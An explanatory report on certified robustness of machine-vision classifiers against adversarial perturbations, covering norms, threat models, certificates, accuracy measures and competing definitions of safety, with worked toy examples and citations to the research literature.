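# Safety guarantees for machine vision against a specified attacker

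## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of a guarantee

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, to the input of a machine-learning system, chosen to make the system err. In machine vision the input is an image and the error is most often a wrong label, as when a road-sign reader mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. For many defences, the evidence is that the designers attacked their own system and the attacks failed. Other defences come with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, and in this field "guarantee" means such a proof.

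A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a vector of h × w values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image has three values per pixel. An image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 values, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space, and altering the image moves that point.

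A classifier turns this vector into a label in two steps. In the notation of *SoK*, a survey of proofs of robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a function f, now usually a neural network, takes the image x and returns one score for each class. The predicted label F(x) is the class with the highest score.

Three pixels are enough to show how this goes wrong. Let the image be x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and let there be two classes, A and B, with the scores

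f_A(x) = x₁ + x₃ and f_B(x) = 2x₂ + 0.8.

A scores 1.30 and B scores 1.20, so the label is A, with a lead of 0.10. Darkening the outer two pixels by 0.03 each and brightening the middle one by 0.03 lowers A to 1.24 and raises B to 1.26. The label flips, although no pixel changes by more than 3% of its range. The attacker can work out from the formulas which way to push each pixel. In a real network, the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes with each pixel, gives the same information.

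*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), records that two groups discovered the phenomenon independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), they studied whether a criminal could get a malicious PDF file past a learned detector, and illustrated their gradient method by altering a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying what neural networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that spam researchers had fooled simpler, linear classifiers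 since 2004.

The weakness persists in newer networks. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, reports that models that process images through the standard image encoder CLIP are severely vulnerable to changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

Vassilev and colleagues use the term evasion for attacks that alter the input of a finished system. They distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, and from model extraction, in which the attacker queries a model to steal it. From here on, this report covers only evasion. The restriction also matters for the proofs, because a proof about a trained network takes its weights as given and can be correct even if someone poisoned the training data.

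### Measuring a change

Write δ for the altered image minus the original. In the three-pixel attack, δ = (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual measures of its size, which go by the name of ℓp norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
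- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ at all. (It is a count and, strictly speaking, not a norm.)

An attacker could also have flipped the toy image by leaving the outer pixels alone and raising the middle one from 0.20 to 0.26, which lifts B to 1.32. The two attacks compare like this:

| Change δ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.052 | 3 | B |
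| (0, +0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | B |

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.03 can alter the whole image but cannot change any single pixel by 0.06. An attacker who may change only one pixel, by any amount, can make that larger change but must leave the rest untouched, so neither attacker is stronger in general.

A norm-bounded attacker can make only changes δ whose size is at most ε, and the perturbation set of x is the set of all images this attacker can make from x. The same ε allows very different changes under different norms. If an attacker shifts all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 8/255, about 0.031, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 but an ℓ2 size 28 times larger, roughly 0.88. Showing that a classifier withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.031 is therefore a much weaker result than showing the same for ℓ∞.

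### Tests and proofs

Suppose a tester checks whether the toy classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 0.03, drawing each pixel's change uniformly at random from that range. Only 1 draw in 324 flips the label, because all three pixels have to move in the harmful direction, and by enough. After 100 draws, the tester has a 73% chance of having seen no failure, and would then truthfully report none even though the classifier can fail within that range.

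The difference between random and chosen perturbations becomes extreme in images with hundreds of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. The perturbations they chose to cause errors were about a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to 0%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) show how easily random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

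So a serious tester searches for errors by following the gradient instead of sampling. This gives much better evidence, but only about the searches the tester ran. In 2013 the designers of a detector for malicious PDF files attacked it themselves, and their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the files. They guessed that the detector's nonlinear form protected it. Biggio and Roli recount that the attack was in effect suited to linear classifiers, and that after Biggio's group published a gradient attack suited to nonlinear ones, the same designers used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

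The same thing happened with defensive distillation, a defence for image classifiers that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. In early tests, it reduced the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, one for each norm above, and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images on the same defended networks. The 0.5% figure therefore applied only to the earlier attacks.

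Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires showing that no attack works. A list of failed attacks, however long, cannot show this, but a proof can. Suppose each pixel in the toy image can change by at most 0.02. The first and third pixels can each cut A's lead by at most 0.02, and the middle pixel can cut it by at most 0.04, since B's score includes it twice. Together they can cut the lead of 0.10 by at most 0.08. A therefore stays ahead by at least 0.02 on every image within the limit, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever test.

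An argument of this kind is a certificate: a proof that the output stays the same for every image in the perturbation set. For an image with the correct label y, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the usual formula, here in the notation used above,

F(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

The difficulty comes from the words "for all". The toy scores are plain sums, so one line of arithmetic gives the worst case. In a deep network, the pixels interact through many layers, and finding the exact worst case can take exponentially long. A verifier, a program that looks for certificates, therefore often uses a cautious estimate instead. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, its successes count as proofs. When it fails, as Li and colleagues note, either an adversarial image exists or the estimate was too loose to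 exclude one.

For the same reason, the certified radius, which is the largest change for which a certificate holds, is generally smaller than the distance to the nearest misclassified image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes certificates as conservative lower bounds on that distance. In the toy case, the label stays the same for changes up to 0.025 per pixel (a lead of 0.10 divided by a total weight of 4), but the proof above covered changes only up to 0.02.

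"For all" also needs a range, so a proof cannot begin until someone has specified the attacker. An attacker without limits can replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a cat, and any useful classifier should then change its label. The claim "no attack exists" is therefore false of any useful classifier unless one defines what counts as an attack. A threat model is the written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers need one as much as provers do, because without it a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

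The toy certificate covers only the attacker specified in its threat model. It holds for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, and it remains true even though an attacker who can change one pixel freely can flip the same image by adding 0.06 to the middle pixel. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the threat model does not break the defence, though it may well show that the defence is of limited use in practice. No certificate can show whether its threat model resembles an attacker anyone has reason to fear.

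### Three accuracies

Each certificate applies to a single image. To judge a classifier, researchers evaluate it on a test set and report three figures that are easy to confuse. Suppose there are 100 test images and one fixed threat model, such as ℓ∞ changes of at most ε.

The classifier labels 90 of the unaltered images correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%.

A tester then attacks those 90 with every available method and flips 35 of them. The other 55 keep their correct labels, so the classifier's empirical robust accuracy is 55%. This is the share of test images it still gets right under the attacks the tester tried.

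Finally, a sound verifier examines the 90 images that the classifier originally got right and certifies 40 of them. The certified accuracy, the share of all images that are both correctly classified and certified, is 40%. Some of the 10 images that the classifier originally got wrong may have provably stable labels too, but they do not count because those labels are wrong.

Certified accuracy can never exceed the accuracy under an attack that keeps to the same threat model. Any altered version of a certified image that the attack produces belongs to that image's perturbation set. The certificate covers every member of the set, so the altered image still gets the correct label. All 40 certified images therefore survive every permitted attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A stronger attack may reduce the number of correctly labeled images from 55 to 47, but it cannot reduce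 it below 40. If an experiment shows certified accuracy above accuracy under attack, either the proof or the code contains an error, or the attack and the proof used different threat models.

This leaves 15 images that no attack has flipped and no proof has covered. The share of images that withstand every permitted change is therefore between 40% and 55%. Better proofs can raise the lower bound, and stronger attacks can reduce the upper one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls this share the robust accuracy at ε and notes that it equals clean accuracy at ε = 0, where the attacker can change nothing.

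The comparison only works if both figures count the same images and assume the same attacker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns network traffic rather than images, reports robustness under attack as a share of the inputs classified correctly before the attack, but certified accuracy as a share of all inputs. On the invented test set, the first calculation would turn 55 out of 100 into 55 out of 90, or 61%, and make the gap to the certified 40% look six points wider than it is. The paper also uses the same number as an ℓ∞ limit for its attacks and an ℓ2 limit for its certificates. It therefore presents the comparison only as a consistency check.

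*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports all three figures for one threat model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, a network trained for certification reached a clean accuracy of 53.69%, an accuracy of 36.69% under the strong standard attack AutoAttack, and a certified accuracy of 35.84%. For fewer than one image in a hundred, the attack failed but robustness was not proved.

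Melis and colleagues also report on a network of the same architecture trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 73.55% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.99%, both clearly better than the first network's. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they list the certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images are a small sample, and the failure may reflect the verifier's limitations more than the network's. The adversarially trained network could well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has proved that it is. A stronger attack could still lower its 41.99% considerably, whereas no attack within the same perturbation limit can reduce the other network's accuracy below 35.84%.

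## How an attacker is specified

Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.84% against an attacker who may only shift colour values, each by up to 8/255. The choice of attacker has three parts, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, call knowledge, capabilities and goal.

Someone attacking a classifier tries to make it give a wrong label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. A proof that the label never changes rules out both. A designer who fears only one error, such as a stop sign being read as a speed limit, could use a weaker proof that the attacker can't cause that error.

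An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model, its weights and its defence, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Rigorous tests concentrate on white-box attacks because, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains, these are the hardest to withstand. The attacker's knowledge hardly matters for a certificate, because knowledge helps an attacker find a harmful image in the perturbation set, and the certificate shows that the set contains none.

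The attacker's capability determines the perturbation set of an image x, written S(x), and therefore what a certificate for x guarantees. Ideally, S(x) contains every image the attacker can really produce from x and no image whose true class differs from that of x. These two demands conflict, and the sets in common use meet them only in part.

### Norm balls

The set for a norm-bounded attacker is a ball around the image:

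S(x) = { x′ ∈ [0, 1]^d : ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε }.

Here d is the number of values in the image, and the condition x′ ∈ [0, 1]^d keeps each value between black and white. The formula is popular partly because it is short and requires no knowledge of what the image shows. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a paper on models that turn images and instructions into actions, still calls the ℓ∞ version the field's standard threat model.

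The attacker in this formula controls every pixel but makes only small changes. People who send images to an online service have this control, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that they could also replace the whole image. The limit ε makes sense only if something forces the attacker to stay inconspicuous.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker in that position, who has taken over a printer of ballot papers and adds noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate so that a classifier reads it as a vote. The noise has to be faint because a voter might otherwise notice it. The attacker could plausibly have white-box knowledge too, since the US standards for voting equipment forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications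 proprietary.

The team printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images, using four research models that are not part of any US election system. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were the most effective in the digital files, but on paper the most effective was ℓ2 or ℓ1 (which limits the sum of all the changes), depending on the model. A norm ball around the digital file describes what the attacker sends to the printer, but the classifier receives a scan, in which the ink, paper and scanner have altered the pixels again.

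### Converting a guarantee from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm always implies something about the others, though often very little. Suppose a proof covers every change with an ℓ2 size of at most r, while the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The largest ℓ2 size this attacker can reach is

‖δ‖2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d · ε²) = ε√d.

The proof therefore covers the attacker if ε√d ≤ r, or equivalently ε ≤ r/√d. This bound cannot be improved without more information about the model or the image, because an attacker with room to shift every value by exactly ε can move the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d.

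A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/388 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.33/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so this certificate does not cover an attacker who shifts every value by one step, an ℓ2 change of 1.52. It covers one-step shifts to at most 16,256 of the values, about 11%.

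No single value can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the whole change, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 also covers ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, or 0.031. It guarantees nothing for larger ℓ2 changes, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the entire change on one value. Using an ℓ2 certificate to prove the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 on the same image.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule. A certificate of radius r in ℓp guarantees a radius of

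min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · r

against an attacker limited in ℓq, with 1/∞ read as 0. They warn that an attacker who switches to another norm may find room that the certificate leaves open, and that users may not realise this when they read the word "guaranteed".

ℓ0 needs separate treatment because it counts the changed values without limiting the size of each change. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who can set any k of them freely can cause an ℓ2 change of up to √k. Turning a single value from black to white is an ℓ2 change of 1, which exceeds the certified radius of 0.5. A certificate with this radius therefore gives no guarantee against stickers.

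### Rotations, patches and physical objects

A norm ball also leaves out changes that people would consider trivial. Gilmer and colleagues mention moving an image sideways by one pixel. If a 28 × 28 image with a black left half and a white right half is shifted one pixel to the right, and the gap is filled with black, the 28 pixels along the boundary turn from white to black. The picture looks the same, but the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 size of √28 ≈ 5.3.

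Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers handle such cases by limiting the parameters of the transformation instead of the pixels. For rotations, the set is

S(x) = { R_θ(x) : |θ| ≤ θ_max },

where R_θ turns the image by the angle θ and works out the new pixel values from the old ones. One number, θ, now describes the whole attack, and S(x) is a curve through the space of images. Translation, scaling and changes of brightness fit the same pattern, with a few more parameters.

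A formula that generates altered images describes attackers who tilt a sign, or who crop a pirated film or record it off a screen to get it past a copyright filter. The guarantee covers only images the formula generates, so a certificate for rotations up to 10° does not cover a 5° rotation with a little noise added, unless the designer adds a norm ball around each rotated image.

A patch attacker has complete freedom inside one region and none outside it. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere,

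S(x) = { (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z : m ∈ M, z ∈ [0, 1]^d },

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, z is the attacker's own image, and M lists the permitted regions. If M contains every square of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the patch covers 2% of the picture and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. Double masking, which a later section explains, proves robustness for sets of this kind.

The formula is a fair model of someone who puts a printed sticker on an object. It overstates this person's power, since no printer produces every colour and no camera records the print exactly. This doesn't weaken a guarantee, because the larger set of attacks still contains the real one. The formula's omissions are more serious. It leaves out a second sticker, a sticker larger than the designer assumed, and one that casts a shadow or reflection outside its own region.

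With stickers and projected light, the attacker really alters a scene, and a camera then turns the scene into an image. One could write

S(x) = { C(s, a, v) : a ∈ A, v ∈ V },

where C is the camera, s the scene, a the attacker's alteration and v the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and daylight. The trouble is C, for which nobody has an exact formula. Designers can enclose the physical attack in a patch set or a norm ball and prove something about that. Or they can go out and measure, as researchers have done with commercial traffic-sign readers.

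Attacks are also harder because the attacker does not control the viewing conditions. Evtimov and colleagues observed that in video, a physical attack may come close to succeeding in some frames and fail in others. They recommend treating this instability as a possible sign of an attack.

A projector can only add light, so a crude model would permit changes with 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ b in the lit area, where b depends on the strength of the projector. This ignores the camera's automatic exposure, which may darken the rest of the image in response. It also misses the danger that a vehicle will treat a projected object as real. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. The label "stop sign" is quite accurate for a projected stop sign, so a guarantee that the label stays the same does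 not address this mistake.

These attacks vary in difficulty. According to Evtimov and colleagues, replacing raw pixels is trivial for anyone with access to them. Adversarial stickers require expert knowledge of machine learning and of the particular model, and projections need a specific arrangement or expensive equipment. None of the formulas accounts for this difficulty, so two attacks in the same set can differ greatly in how likely anyone is to try them.

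### When the set is too large

A larger perturbation set makes for a stronger guarantee, but only up to a point. Beyond it, the guarantee forces the model to make errors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest change that turns an image into one of another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

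O gives the label that people would assign, y is the true label of x, and ⊥ stands for images in which people recognise no class. If ε is at least ε*(x), the perturbation set contains an image that people would put in another class. A model that labels x correctly and is certified for all changes up to ε must also give this image the label y, which is wrong. Better training cannot prevent this error, because it follows from the certificate.

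Researchers have certified MNIST digit classifiers for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, which let an attacker raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6. With a slightly larger limit of 0.5, every image's perturbation set would include the same plain grey image. A model gives that image only one label, so no model could be certified at that limit on digits of two different classes.

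Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. For 100 test digits, they searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit towards it within that limit. One team member altered another 50 digits by hand. The team then asked 40 people to label the altered images. For 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

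The network still gave 96% of the automatic images their original labels, as expected from its certificates. Measured against the labels that people gave, its accuracy was 63% on the automatic images and 12% on the handmade ones. The proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but the assumption that every image in the set still shows the same digit was false.

For photographs, the usual limits are probably still small enough that a permitted change doesn't alter what a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. But they also show that an ℓ2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, whereas random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible, so no ℓ2 limit can allow that noise and exclude the pineapple.

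A distance measure that agreed perfectly with human labels would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. This is because anyone who had such a measure could label any image correctly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

### Measuring a change by its direction

An imperfect measure may still improve on the norms. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), propose one called Projected Displacement, or PD, which depends on where a change leads as well as on how large it is. They take training images x̃ that belong to other classes than x. Each of them defines an unsafe direction

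u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖2,

an arrow of length 1 from x towards x̃. The threat of a change δ is the furthest it goes in any unsafe direction, as a fraction of half the distance to the image that lies there:

PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖2).

The product ⟨δ, u⟩ = δ₁u₁ + … + δ_d u_d measures how far δ moves the image along u. A threat of 1 means the change has moved the image halfway towards some image of another class.

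For example, let x = (0.2, 0.2) be a two-pixel image, and let the only training image of another class be x̃ = (1.0, 0.2). The images are 0.8 apart, and half that distance is 0.4. Brightening the first pixel of x by 0.2 has a threat of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Darkening that pixel by 0.2 or brightening the second pixel by 0.2 has a threat of 0, although all three changes have the same size in every ℓp norm.

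The example also shows a weakness of PD. The second pixel can take any value without adding to the threat, simply because no training image of another class lies in that direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that an ideal version of PD, computed from the true boundaries between classes, assigns a threat of at least 1 to every image of another class. The practical version estimates those boundaries from examples and has no such guarantee.

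They tested PD on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 50 representative training images per class. They applied 30 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to 5,000 photographs and set the threshold for a high threat at 1. They regard all of these corruptions as leaving the true label intact. Even severe blur and noise mostly stayed below the threshold, though many of these changes were as large in ℓ∞ as replacing the photograph with one from another class. They also count compression among the large but safe changes that PD can be used to identify.

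Severe weather effects and digital changes scored high, which the paper attributes to the loss of most of the information in the picture. It reports much less on occlusion. It tests four kinds, including spatter and cut-out squares, and mentions mild occlusion when discussing the shortcomings of ℓ∞, but does not list occlusion among the changes to which PD assigns a low threat.

These results are averages over many photographs, and single images can differ. In one example from the paper, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The change that turns the rose hip into something else has a threat of 3.16, far above the 0.82 for noise and 0.38 for altered colour saturation. But motion blur scores 1.30, which is above the threshold even though the fruit is still recognisable.

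PD specifies an attacker but proves nothing about any classifier. To measure its effect, Muthukumar and colleagues attacked published robust models with ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, then moved the attacked images back into the PD set. The strongest model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. This is empirical robust accuracy, and it is probably too high because the attack did not search the smaller set from the start. Muthukumar and colleagues note that attacks adapted to the threat model often give a lower and more accurate estimate.

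Some proofs cover sets that are not round. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) describes certificates based on random noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, so the certified region also extends further in some directions.

### Whether real attackers keep to small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object to the whole enterprise of small changes, at least as a contribution to security. They sort attackers by what restricts them:

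- An attacker may have to make a change to a given image that nobody can distinguish from the original.
- Someone who streams a pirated boxing match may alter the video visibly, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards do not find suspicious.
- A spammer can compose any image that delivers the advertisement.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition anything whatever.

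They found real or plausible cases for the last four, but no compelling case for the first, which is the closest match to the norm ball. The usual example is a stop sign with subtle alterations, and they reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They also criticise benchmarks for starting the attacker with a random test image to alter, since a spammer starts with an empty page.

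Evtimov and colleagues came to a similar view after examining the security of deployed systems with millions of users. They write that most of the attackers who matter cannot make small changes to pixels and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. The ballot printer described by Kamal and colleagues is perhaps the closest example of an attacker who is limited to small changes, since it must start from a given ballot and add noise that escapes notice. But the voter has no clean copy to compare it with, so the ballot only has to look normal.

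Mangal and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers are not so restricted, and also too strong, because few of them control every pixel. They still defend this attacker model as a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer when people can see no difference must be relying on something other than what the picture shows, and that is a defect whether or not anyone exploits it.

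They also argue that a proof needs a formally defined set of images, and "all images that look the same" has no formal definition. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might then fool both networks, which would make the certificate worthless. Norm balls are formally defined, and the methods developed for them carry over to rotations and other transformations with bounded parameters.

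The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gilmer and colleagues deny that resisting small changes makes a system secure, and Mangal and colleagues claim only that a secure system must resist them. The remaining dispute is whether this resistance justifies the accuracy lost in achieving it. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the network trained for certification was 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a sign reader that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

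Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in theory, provided that images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart. Present methods still reduce accuracy, however, and can also cause less obvious errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one on images altered so that people saw a different digit.

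Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, not only in vision. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model itself, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model. Many systems allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number, while most black-box attacks in the literature needed between 100 and 1,000. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites an earlier collaboration between researchers and industry that could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients.

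Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They judge white-box evasion impractical against the average company, but black-box evasion realistic. They make exceptions for models attackers have already stolen and for models inside products customers can take apart. They also ask researchers to design benchmarks with more realistic threat models.

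Part of their case is a calculation of how much accuracy a robust model can give up before it makes more errors than an ordinary one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks cause the robust model no extra errors, and that all errors are equally harmful. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models break even at z = A · p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

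This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation permits a loss of 8.7 points. A system that labels holiday photographs and one that reads stop signs would therefore call for different decisions, even if both faced the same attacker.

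## What "safe" means once the attacker is specified

The perturbation set S(x) defines which altered images a proof has to cover. The property to prove about those images is a separate choice, and researchers have used "safe" and "robust" for several different properties. A classifier can have some of these properties and still be useless in practice.

The weakest concerns one image and asks only that the output stay constant:

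F(x′) = F(x) for all x′ ∈ S(x).

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) gave an early version in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Ideally a classifier would label every image as a person does, but nobody can write that as a formal specification, so they replaced it with a condition a program can check. The user chooses a region η around the image x and a family Δ of manipulations, such as scratches or a change of camera angle. The decision at x is safe if no manipulation in Δ changes the label within η. Together, η and Δ serve the same purpose as S(x).

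This definition assumes that people would give every image in η the same label. A verifier can't check that assumption, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that it can be false by redrawing digits within a certified limit. Safety in this sense also applies to a single decision, so a network may be safe at one photograph of a car and unsafe at another. Huang and colleagues contrast it with risk, the probability of error on an image drawn at random.

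### The maximum safe radius

For a norm-bounded attacker, one can also ask how large the ball around x could grow before the label changes somewhere inside it. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, call this distance the maximum safe radius. If any change of label counts as a failure, it is

MSR(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖p : x′ ∈ [0, 1]^d, F(x′) ≠ F(x) }.

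Wu and colleagues mostly work with a targeted version, which measures the distance to the nearest image that receives one particular wrong label. This distance can be much larger than the distance to the nearest image that receives any wrong label. A sign reader might confuse two speed limits after a slight change to the image, but read a stop sign as a speed limit only after a drastic one.

A certified radius is a lower bound on the maximum safe radius, and every successful attack gives an upper bound. For real networks, the gap between the two can be wide. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a network classified a traffic-light image as "go right or straight", but after a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.88, it classified the image as "go left or straight". The maximum safe radius of that image is therefore at most 0.88, but the attack alone can't rule out a misclassification from a much smaller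 change.

### Constant and correct

A label can be constant and wrong. The stronger condition brings in the true label y:

F(x′) = y for all x′ ∈ S(x).

Certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that meet this condition. Checking the condition requires the true label of x, so a deployed system can't check it on new inputs.

Even this formula depends on y still being the right answer for x′. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new label with. In the table, O again stands for the label people would give.

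| F(x′) has to equal | Name of the definition | When a mismatch is a real error |
|---|---|---|
| F(x), the old prediction | prediction change | if F(x) was right and the true label is the same for x′ |
| O(x), the true label of the original | corrupted instance | if the true label is the same for x′ |
| O(x′), the true label of the altered image | error region | always |

All three definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and every image in S(x) has the same true label as x. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because the other two need assumptions that do not hold in general. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone would have to know the true label of every image in the ball. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that adopts it under the name "exact-in-the-ball", acknowledges that the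 rival definition has the obvious advantage of needing only the classifier and the correct label of x.

The choice of definition can determine whether robustness is possible at all. Under the prediction-change definition, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, because its prediction never changes. Under the error-region definition, Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit for every classifier whose inputs are strings of n random bits. If the classifier errs on 1% of the strings, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can make it err on half of them. For n = 10,000, that is 117 bits, just over 1% of the string. Diochnos and colleagues note that the theorem does not carry over to photographs, which are nothing like random bits.

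### Averages over many images

An operator usually wants to know about images that nobody has seen yet. The natural quantity is the expected worst-case error, which Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls the robust risk. A safety requirement then puts a limit α on it:

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of 1{F(x′) ≠ y} ] ≤ α.

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. For each image the attacker makes the most harmful permitted change, and the formula averages the resulting errors over the distribution of images.

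If a model's certified accuracy on a test set is 40%, its average worst-case error on that set is at most 60%. Ordinary statistics can extend this bound to future images. If the test images were drawn randomly, the standard error of the 40% figure is half a percentage point with 10,000 images and about five points with 100. PROSAC, described in the section on defences tested by attack, is a statistical test for a related limit.

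A limit on average error does not guarantee a correct result for any particular image. A limit of 5% allows a sign reader to fail on every example of one rare sign. It also assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call measuring robustness on a test set offline certification, and warn that this assumption is hard to guarantee when someone is trying to break the system. The spammer who starts from an empty page, for example, does not draw x from any test distribution. Certifying each image as it arrives, which they call online certification, avoids the assumption but requires a way to handle images that fail certification.

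### Robustness everywhere

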